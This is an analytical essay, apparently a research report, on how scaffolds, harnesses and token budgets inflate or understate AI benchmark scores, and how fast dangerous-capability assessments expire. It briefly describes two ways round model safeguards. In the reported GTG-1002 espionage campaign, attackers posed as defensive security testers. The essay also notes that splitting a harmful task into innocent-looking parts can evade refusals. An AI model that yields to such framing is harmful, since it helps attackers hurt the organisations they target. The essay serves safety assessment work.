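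*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted older messages instead of dropping them. With these changes, the model also wrote about a sixth as much text.

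OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the next model itself in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% result about $26,000.

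The two best scores come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Astra therefore did much better with the least reasoning effort in the second harness than with the most in the first.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 99.9%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Under that harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, and the other 37 points of the gap came from changing the harness.

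In the terms used earlier, those 37 points are shortfall rather than growth, because OpenAI's customers already had access to the settings when Astra came out. ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is the relevant one for a dangerous-capability assessment, since a capable attacker would use those features.

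ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and Astra used this to write part of its own scaffold. For each game, it built tools such as a maze solver and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. For longer games, it also wrote small software libraries.

### Scaffolds against models on a leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues asked more broadly whether differences in performance depend more on the model or the scaffold. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for agents on tests of coding, web use, science and general assistance. Their data cover 18 models, many of which ran in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the particular test.

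The price of a run and the test it came from explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the names of the scaffolds improved the prediction more than adding the names of the models did. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general-purpose one for about a hundredth of the price.

The finding that scaffolds explained more than models is weaker than it sounds. Better models usually cost more, so the price of a run captures part of the difference between them and leaves less for the model names to explain. The gains also depend on the general-purpose scaffold used for comparison, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. They call the analysis a first pass, and Claude Opus did the data work under their direction. They have no data over time, so they can't show how quickly scaffolds are improving.

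The price finding matters for C(t), since cheaper attempts raise it for an actor with little money.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that on most of the tests, the ranking of models changed substantially with the scaffold. This appears to contradict Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which found that rankings stay stable even when scaffolds are new. Ndzomga studied eight sets of tasks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

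The two studies rank different things. Ndzomga wanted to save money by running agents (models together with their scaffolds) on only some of a benchmark's tasks. He chose the tasks using agents from some scaffolds, then checked whether those tasks ranked agents from another scaffold in the same order as the full benchmark did. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match) and about 90% of pairs in the same order. He didn't test whether one model beats another in every scaffold.

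CORE-Bench results show how both findings can be true. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 49 points in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 led by 2.5 points in OpenCode. A subset of tasks could still rank all four model-scaffold pairs correctly, consistent with Ndzomga's result, even though the order of the two models depends on the scaffold.

Ndzomga's other finding matters more for safety. The subset was much worse at predicting an agent's actual score when the scaffold was new, explaining about 65% of the variation, compared with 90% when the tests included agents from the same scaffold. He recommends running only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, but warns against this method for claims about absolute capability. Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires such a claim, because the assessor has to know whether the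 model can do something dangerous, not just how it ranks against other models.

### Why some scaffolds hurt, and whose fit best

Scaffolds often make a model perform worse by withholding information it needs. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness dropped old moves and discarded reasoning. Scaffolds that split up a task can lose information at each handover, because the copy doing the work sees only part of it. Extra structure can also hurt the performance of a model that isn't good enough to use it. In Starace's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 22.6% of the easier questions when it had to write a full plan and then follow it, and it did better with its other scaffolds. A scaffold may also require the model to work in an unfamiliar way, as CORE-Agent seems to have done with GPT-5.4.

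A developer has an advantage because it can train the model and build the scaffold together. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately, keep that reasoning in the conversation, and continue from a summary when the conversation gets long. A scaffold that works the same way gives the model input similar to what it had in training. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could likewise train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, although their data can't show whether it does.

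Their data show Claude models doing exceptionally well in Claude Code on the earlier version of CORE-Bench, but on the corrected version, Opus 4.6 did slightly better in CORE-Agent. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5. It also found no clear advantage for the newer tools, as neither commercial scaffold did better on METR's time-horizon tasks.

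A reply to the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR has tested models in both Claude Code and Codex. The essay had argued that much of the recent progress in practice came from these two tools, and that METR's chart misses it because METR doesn't test models in them. METR compared the tools with scaffolds that its staff had worked on for a long time, so its result doesn't mean that they add little. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study. A developer's scaffold is probably much better than a badly matched one and about as good as a well-made one.

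It therefore makes sense for an assessor to start with the developer's scaffold and then try others. GPT-5.4's result in CORE-Agent alone would have been badly misleading, but testing Opus 4.6 only in Claude Code would have missed three tasks that the model could do in a scaffold from outside Anthropic.

### Tests of behaviour

Capability tests measure the best a model can do. Developers also test how a model tends to behave, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or agrees with a user who is wrong. The three scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding* had much smaller effects on behaviour.

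The study scored 60,112 responses. A scaffold that let the model reason and call simple tools lowered measured safety by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first answer lowered it by the same amount. Both effects were within the 2-point margin set in advance as too small to matter. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test.

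The third scaffold splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model, and combines the replies. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Most of the copies never saw the multiple-choice options, so they answered a different question from the test's. On the questions about agreeing with the user, Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse in this scaffold, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Such opposite changes nearly cancel out when averaged, which helps explain why the choice of scaffold seemed to matter so little overall.

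These results don't conflict with those from CORE-Bench or GAIA. Each item was a single question, so a scaffold that helps an agent remember what it did 200 steps ago would add little. The tools were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text, and only about a quarter of the responses in the tool-using scaffold called any of them. The study is good evidence that putting a model in a simple loop usually doesn't change how it answers questions about bias or truth, but it isn't evidence about how much a scaffold adds on a long task.

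Behaviour still matters for dangerous capabilities, because a refusal can stop someone from using them. Someone who splits a harmful job into innocent-looking parts may get around a refusal, because each copy of the model has too little context to identify the purpose of the whole job. The third scaffold lost the answer options in much the same way.

### A real attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to run attacks, connecting a released model to existing security tools without altering it. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it with high confidence to the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the model did 80–90%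 of the work. Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* adds that the group got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the attacks as defensive tests for a security firm.

The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's estimate, and nobody knows how well the group would have done without Claude. The group was presumably already skilled, so the case is not evidence of what a novice could do. It shows that outsiders can carry out a serious attack by combining a developer's own scaffold with ordinary tools. Any capability added by tools that already existed when Anthropic released the model counts as shortfall.

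### Whether the gains carry over to dangerous tasks

Even if the numbers above are right, there are reasons to doubt that they matter for safety. Engineers often improve a scaffold by running it on a benchmark and fixing the failures. Some of those fixes, such as getting the answer format right, may help with nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialist scaffolds in their data may be overfitted (tuned so closely to one test that they do worse elsewhere). The tasks in these studies were also mostly about reproducing research, finding facts and playing games, and none of the studies compared scaffolds on a substantial set of dangerous tasks.

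Overfitting can't easily explain the largest gap, though. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.4 did far better in Codex CLI, a general coding tool, than in CORE-Agent, the scaffold written for the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues also tested Codex CLI on 19 new tasks, mostly from fields outside the original benchmark, such as physics and engineering. It scored between 84.2% and 100%, depending on the model and settings, so its ability was not limited to the original tasks. They ran CORE-Agent with two Claude models while building the new set, but their table of scores covers only Codex CLI, so it can't show whether the gap between the scaffolds would have been as large on the new tasks.

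METR's 2024 experiment is better protected against overfitting because METR kept its tasks out of all its development and training. It found the smallest gain, which supports the sceptic's case. But METR thought its tasks might understate the gains on dangerous tasks. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to do ordinary work well and had probably spent less effort on the abilities an attacker needs, which may leave outsiders more room to improve them.

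Whether a scaffold's gain carries over to other tasks depends on where the gain comes from. A scaffold that keeps an agent's notes and reasoning should help with any job of several hundred steps, such as a puzzle game or a break-in, because the agent needs to remember what it has found. A fix for the quirks of one benchmark won't help with other tasks.

Retries and answer selection need a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. An attacker can often see at once whether an attempt to break into a computer system worked, so these parts of a scaffold should help with hacking about as much as with programming. A laboratory experiment may take days and use up expensive materials, so a scaffold that doubles an agent's score on coding tasks by making many cheap attempts will probably add much less to laboratory work.

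## How quickly assessment results age

Researchers have often measured how much a scaffold adds to a fixed model, but they have rarely measured how quickly these gains arrive. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, had no data over time. An assessor needs both measurements to estimate expiry time, the time until the model could reach the threshold with the tools then available. The little evidence on speed comes mostly from studies with other purposes.

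### Measuring a gain in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may reflect a much bigger improvement than ten extra points on a quiz, so nobody can combine gains on different tests into one trend. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor of extra training compute that would improve a model as much as a given enhancement does. It takes four steps to calculate:

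1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights generated 100 answers to each mathematical word problem, and a copy trained to recognise correct solutions chose one. This system beat the 175-billion-weight version, which answered directly and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Generating many answers and selecting one therefore improved performance more than that increase in training compute did.

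When no two models allow such a direct comparison, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assume that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, one team added 8 percentage points by improving how it trained the copy that checks the answers. A model with about 200 times as much training compute had scored 20 points higher, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the 8-point gain was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

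The table gives some of their estimates. The one-off cost is the extra training needed, as a share of the original training compute, and the running cost is a multiple of the model's normal cost per answer.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (a model trained to call a calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
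| WebGPT (a model trained to use a browser) | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks; about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| LATS (a scaffold that explores and tests several solutions) | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
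| Training on human demonstrations and ratings | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people could therefore afford to improve a model that only a few companies could afford to train, although ordinary customers can use only the enhancements that don't change the model's weights.

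Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers who invent an enhancement usually choose its tests and tend to pick ones where it does well. Two of the 13 estimates compare models from different families, which differ in more than compute. The figure for step-by-step reasoning relies on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it is, so the enhancement looked more valuable. The estimated gain was much smaller with data from newer models.

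A large gain can also occur simply because extra compute hardly helps on that test. Under the straight-line method, one combination of cleaner training data and majority voting was equivalent to 1,200,000 times the compute on a hard mathematics test and 12 times on a set of science questions. Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high.

Another limitation matters more for dangerous capabilities. If a model can't do a task at all without a tool, no amount of compute would let the bare model match its performance with the tool, so the gain has no meaningful value. The paper therefore gives no estimate for most scaffolds, including Coscientist, which connected GPT-4 to chemistry equipment. The measure works best for enhancements that improve a model's answers to questions and worst for those that let it act.

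### From compute to months

A gain in compute can also be expressed as time. Suppose effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient training methods) grows by a factor G each year. A gain of g is then worth

12 × ln(g) / ln(G) months

of ordinary progress in training. If training compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, G is 15, so a gain of 5 is worth about 7 months and a gain of 20 about 13 months.

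The table is calculated from several assumed growth rates, and the results depend heavily on them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an older estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year.

| Assumed yearly growth | G | Gain of 5 | Gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
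| Compute 2.5 times, efficiency unchanged | 2.5 | 21 months | 39 months |
| Compute 5 times, efficiency unchanged | 5 | 12 months | 22 months |
| Compute 2.5 times, efficiency 3 times | 7.6 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Compute 5 times, efficiency 3 times | 15 | 7 months | 13 months |
| Compute 10 times, efficiency 3 times | 30 | 6 months | 11 months |

The months measure the size of a gain. A gain worth 13 months makes today's model perform like a model without the enhancement that developers would finish training 13 months later. The enhancement could appear the day after the test, immediately putting the result 13 months' worth of progress out of date. To estimate how quickly results age, researchers also need to know how often enhancements appear and how well they combine.

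### A draft estimate of the speed

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, an undated draft by Lifland, Becker and Campos, is an attempt to estimate directly how quickly assessment results age. They wrote it for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, because the capabilities of a stolen or openly published model keep growing as people add to it.

They began with Davidson and colleagues' enhancements, added a few more, and ordered them by publication date. They then guessed the gain from each on an "average task". WebGPT's browser, for example, gave a gain of perhaps 20 on answering questions but little on other tasks, so they counted it as 8.

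They also allowed for overlap, since a model that already has a browser gains less from a search engine. Their rule raises the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. They estimated a gain of 9 from a browser and a text-retrieval system together and a gain of 7 from Toolformer, which made the total gain from tools 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.

To combine the five types of enhancement, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and discounted each one more than the last:

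total = G₁ × G₂^0.6 × G₃^0.36 × G₄^0.216 × G₅^0.13

The resulting trend was tenfold growth in compute-equivalent gain per year. Changing the 0.6 to other values they thought defensible gave growth of about 4 to 40 times a year. At the 15-fold growth assumed above, a tenfold yearly gain is worth about ten months of progress, so an old model with new add-ons would almost keep pace with new models that had none. At 40 times a year, the old model would overtake them, which is hard to believe.

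Even the central estimate looks too high. Lifland and colleagues' totals for October 2023 were 169 for better fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompts, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools, which the formula combines into a total gain of about 45,000. But elsewhere in the draft they say that no enhancement could practically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which caps the gain on that task below 10,000. They add that such limits probably exist for many tasks.

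The trend also includes training on human demonstrations and ratings, which no longer makes results go out of date because developers now do it before release, so assessors test models that already have the gain. Some of the rise also came from using more compute per answer. In the other direction, the draft omits enhancements that nobody had quantified. Lifland and colleagues expected these errors to roughly cancel out, but they asked readers not to take the number too seriously and concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommended testing combinations of enhancements on fixed models and tracking the scores without converting them into compute.

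### Outsiders and ARC-AGI-2

Dated scores on a public test come closer to such a record. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle games discussed earlier, is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few examples of a hidden rule that the solver has to apply to a new case. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, dates the test's release to early 2025. ARC Prize checks the leading systems on a "semi-private" set that it doesn't publish, which limits how far anyone can tune a system to the answers.

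*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025), a forum post, discusses the first scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and for Deep Think, a costlier mode that reasons for longer. On 20 November, the start-up Poetiq announced preliminary results for a system it had built around Gemini 3 Pro. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), ARC Prize then verified a score of 54% for Poetiq's system at $30.57 per puzzle, compared with 45% at $77.16 for Deep Think. ARC Prize reported the result on 5 December, according to IntuitionLabs, a company blog.

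OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the same month. By 25 December, Poetiq had used it to reach 75% on the public set (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). A few weeks later, the independent researcher Johan Land reported 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 per puzzle (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, 2026).

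| Comparison score | Outsider's score | Puzzle set | Time between | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 45% (November 2025) | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, 54% | Semi-private | 2 days to the announcement, 17 to ARC Prize's report | 9 points |
| Best earlier score, about 60% | Poetiq with GPT-5.2, 75% | Public | Less than 25 days after GPT-5.2's release | About 15 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% (December 2025) | Land, 72.9% | Semi-private | 5 to 9 weeks | 18.7 points |

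None of these rows compares the same model with and without a scaffold. Deep Think is stronger than the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro that Poetiq used, so the scaffold probably added more than 9 points. Land compared his solver with the best single models on the leaderboard, not with its own components run alone. He listed one of those models as "Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%". ARC Prize credits 54% to Poetiq and lists Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%, as the best commercial model at the time, so even a specialist like Land seems to have mistaken a scaffold's score for a model's.

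Land's solver has models work on each puzzle separately in text, images and code, which produces varied answers. A judging model then reads all the reasoning in one long prompt and picks an answer. It can choose a correct answer that only one attempt found, which majority voting would reject. Land reports that detailed instructions and repeated refinement made the attempts more alike and lowered the score.

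The short times in the table are evidence of how quickly outsiders exploit a new model, but they are weaker evidence that results age quickly. Poetiq could hardly have invented its whole system in two days, so it presumably adapted one it had built for earlier models. Anyone with that system could have had the gain as soon as Gemini 3 Pro came out, so it counts as a shortfall in any test that used the plain model. Land's gain is harder to classify. Generating several answers and selecting one was an old idea, but his way of judging them may have been new, in which case part of the 18.7 points is growth.

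METR's experiment with GPT-4 suggests much slower growth. About nine months after OpenAI released the version tested, the experiment found no clear gain from a better scaffold. Outsiders may find it easier to improve results on visual puzzles, because a solver can test a proposed rule on the examples before answering, which isn't possible in many real tasks.

### What better elicitation is worth in time

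Pimpale and colleagues estimated the value of elicitation by forecasting when agents would reach a given score with simple scaffolds and with highly developed ones. Their own scaffold had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29 points lower with this set-up than with the best public scaffold.

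The low-elicitation forecast fitted a curve to results from 17 models tested in a simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best published scores. Both used release dates to predict how highly users would rate future models, then used those ratings to predict test scores.

| Score to reach | Best public scaffolds | Simple scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | January 2028 | 22 months |
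| 90% on Cybench (hacking tasks) | December 2026 | June 2027 | 6 months |

The forecast is very uncertain. For SWE-bench Verified with good scaffolds, the 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The forecast also left out gains from models that reason for longer before answering, and the high-elicitation data mixed many scaffolds. Still, the differences in the table, which come from a separate method, are of the same order as the 7 to 21 months that a compute-equivalent gain of 5 corresponds to under most of the growth rates above.

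The hacking figure is more relevant to dangerous capabilities, and it may be too low. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap on Cybench was small because people had put much less effort into scaffolds for it. More work on hacking scaffolds could therefore widen the gap without any change to the models.

These results concern elicitation at one point in time. The best scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated from 2024, before the forecasting paper came out in February 2025, so the 29-point gap was a shortfall in the simple test. It doesn't measure how much scaffolds for that model improved afterwards.

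### Old models in new papers

Published research has a different kind of lag, between the models it tests and the strongest ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, screened 112,303 records of papers from 2022 to early 2026 and kept 18,574 that tested language models in areas such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 of these, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and sets GPT-5 at 150.

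The median paper was 10.45 points behind, a little less than one major generation of models. That figure depends on when the researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't state. Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 with a year's delay. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The size of the gap is therefore less well supported than its existence. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that the gap widens by about 4 points a year.

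The index gives a model the same score whatever scaffold a researcher used, so the measured gap reflects only the choice of model, not weak elicitation. Some of the tested models were old, and others were cheaper versions of a better model. In 4,014 papers, the same developer had released a stronger model in the same family within 90 days of the one tested, and the median difference between the two was 12.63 points. That median depends heavily on one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which accounts for 2,588 of those papers. If GPT-4 is dated to OpenAI's own release date, the pair falls one day outside the 90-day window and the median drops to 8.54.

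Weak elicitation would add to the gap, but most papers give too little information to estimate by how much. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of 4,766 papers. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had access to them. Of those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

One illustrative calculation multiplied the effects of nine possible weaknesses in a test of SWE-bench Verified, which took a score of 80.8% down to 9.9%. Only three of the nine factors came from direct measurements, and in each of those the model changed too. The calculation shows that small omissions can compound, but not how much of the gap comes from old models and how much from poor set-ups.

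About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. A reader who relies on such a conclusion applies the result to newer models and better tools, and the paper may offer no evidence about either.

### A worked expiry time

As a hypothetical example, assessors test a model whose capability threshold is set at the performance it would reach, without enhancements, if trained with 20 times more compute. The test result goes out of date when enhancements together improve the model as much as that extra compute would.

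If gains grow steadily by a factor r each year, the expiry time is 12 × ln(20)/ln(r) months. With Lifland and colleagues' central estimate of r = 10, this is about 16 months. If the assessors used a poor scaffold and missed a fivefold gain that was already available, the remaining gain is 20/5 = 4, and the expiry time falls to about 7 months.

| Assumed growth in gains per year | Good elicitation on the test day | Assessors missed a gain of 5 |
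|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 26 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 16 months | 7 months |
| 40 times | 10 months | 4.5 months |

A shortfall of 5 therefore costs as much time as a large error in the growth rate.

If gains arrive in jumps, a result can go out of date in a single day. For example, nothing useful might appear for five months, and then in the sixth someone publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score by 25 points. Monthly re-tests would have shown no ageing before then.

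If the scaffold gives a gain of only 10, the result still holds, but a tool with a gain of 3 might follow. If the two gains multiply, the total is 30 and the result is out of date. If they overlap as Lifland and colleagues assumed, the total is 10 × 3^0.6, or about 19.3, and the result just holds. Researchers would have to test the scaffold and the tool together to find out which is true.

Jumps also make an average expiry time a poor guide. If decisive tools arrived at random, with an average wait of 16 months, about 17% of results would expire within three months, while more than a fifth would still hold after two years. A developer who planned to re-test after 16 months would be too late in most cases.

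### New models against new tools

Ageing matters less if a better model soon replaces the one that assessors tested. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the leading companies release new models every few weeks or months. On ARC-AGI-2, IntuitionLabs lists 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 52.9% for GPT-5.2, which followed a month or so later. That 35-point rise is larger than any of the scaffold gains above. GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's verified 54% in less than a month, and Gemini 3 Pro had already overtaken the best systems that outsiders had built on older models.

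An attacker who can use the newer model has little reason to improve the old one. If a developer replaces a model after six months and then withdraws the old one, only one of the six expiry times in the table would matter.

This argument depends on the attacker being able to access the new model on similar terms. The developer may restrict it, charge more for it, or train it to refuse requests that the old model accepts. A model with published weights also stays available indefinitely. The Decoder reports that Poetiq built a system on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B that scored over 40% on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for less than a cent per puzzle. If such a model stays in use for three years, it outlasts every expiry time in the table.

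People keep using old models after newer ones are released. In Gringras and Salahshoor's data for early 2026, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the most common model, and GPT-4, released in 2023, came second. Researchers may keep using a model for reasons that don't apply to companies or attackers, such as cost or comparison with earlier work.

Frequent releases also restart the process, because each new model comes with its own assessment. Outsiders may already have scaffolds ready for the model, as Poetiq seems to have had for Gemini 3 Pro. For short-lived models, the greatest risk is therefore that outsiders show in the first days or weeks that the assessment underestimated the model. Capability gains from later tools matter more for models that stay in use longer.

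An old model's capabilities probably grow more slowly as they approach the best that any scaffold could get from it. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gain more from enhancements than smaller ones, which also suggests that an ageing model will benefit less from techniques designed for newer models. They propose studying whether there is a ceiling on the total gain. For a model with published weights, that ceiling would be more useful to know than the speed of improvement, because the developer can't withdraw the model when the assessment goes out of date.

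## Safety margins for tools that do not exist yet

A developer that can't re-test a model every time someone publishes a scaffold can try to allow for later scaffolds when it runs the test. People in the field call this allowance a safety margin or safety buffer. If it is wide enough, a result can stay reliable until the next scheduled test, and the fourth premise of the case against relying on old results no longer holds.

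Developers can allow for future tools by acting before the model's score reaches the threshold, testing the model in the strongest set-up they can assemble, or assuming it has a dangerous capability unless they can show otherwise. These methods protect against different errors, so developers can combine them.

### Acting below the threshold

Davidson and colleagues argued that assessors should treat any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound, because later enhancements may make the model more capable. They proposed that developers take protective measures, such as restricting access, before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. If a developer considers a score of 50% on some test dangerous, it might act at 30%.

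The buffer can also be built into the scoring. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 12% of the time on five of a test's ten tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 6%, but it has reached the threshold. A low pass mark suits gains that come from repeated attempts, but it gives no warning about tasks the model always fails because it lacks a tool.

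In its example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) adjusts the model's score instead. METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level is four times as long as the one before. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get L, then convert it into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

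One of METR's sample models succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at levels 0 to 4 and on none at higher levels. Its L is 3.34, so its H is about 1.7 hours.

The evaluators then adjust the score to allow for what the model might do after, for example, "n months of elicitation effort", and compare the adjusted score with the threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the developer's plans. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to allow for fine-tuning by anyone, which matters less if it keeps the model on its own servers. If evaluators expected the horizon to double before the next test and wanted to cover one further sudden doubling, they would treat the 1.7-hour model as a 6.8-hour model, which would pass with a threshold of eight hours but not four.

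METR didn't say how large the adjustment should be, but it pointed to its GPT-4 experiment, where a better scaffold added a statistically insignificant 8 points, as a rough guide to the size of such gains. Its only cut-off was one hour. Below that, METR thought it unlikely that releasing the model, or even training a successor with four times the effective compute, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR's later estimates use a different method, but they put Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly five hours, so the leading models are now above this cut-off.

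### Testing with the strongest set-up

A safety margin has less to cover if the original test missed little of the model's capability. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks evaluators to use the best scaffold and tools available and, if they have several versions, to report the highest-performing one.

METR also has evaluators sort the model's failures by cause. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, as when the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. Evaluators can fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. Evaluators try to fix these on practice tasks, but any that remain in the test still count as failures. When evaluators count a spurious failure as a success, the score includes an improvement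 that nobody has made yet.

The weak point of METR's guidelines is that a failure counts as real if the tool that would prevent it takes a lot of work to build. One of METR's examples was an agent that couldn't compress the state of a long task to fit its context window. Context compaction has since eased that problem, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on simulated cyberattacks when its scaffold uses compaction. Evaluators who followed the guidelines in 2024 would have left such failures in the score, and a later tool removed some of them. METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and described them as reasoned guesses.

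OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators starts from the claim an evaluator wants to make, because a scaffold that suits one claim can undermine another.

| Claim | Scaffold to choose |
|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
| One model outperforms another | The same scaffold for both, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget |
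| The safeguards withstand attack | A scaffold built for the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question |

Only the first row gives an estimate of dangerous capability. A shared scaffold makes a comparison fair, but it can leave out features that one model needs, as the Standard harness did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The Codex baseline that OpenAI asks for on its own models is only a minimum, so evaluators still have to look for something better. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies, which is more questionable because it may suit OpenAI's models best.

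### Why a score with a spending limit is a lower bound

The token budget matters as much as the scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The agent starts with a foothold and has to carry out a long attack, such as the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", with no defenders working against it. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. If the 59% is a relative gain, an agent that had completed 10 steps would complete about 16. AISI ran some models only five times at the larger budget, so the exact figure is uncertain.

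A run that stops at 100 million tokens without finishing might have finished at 120 million, or never, so the score shows only what the model can do within that limit. Even if performance levels off as the token budget grows, that plateau holds only for the model and scaffold tested. The agents in METR's GPT-4 experiment stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but newer models were still improving at 100 million.

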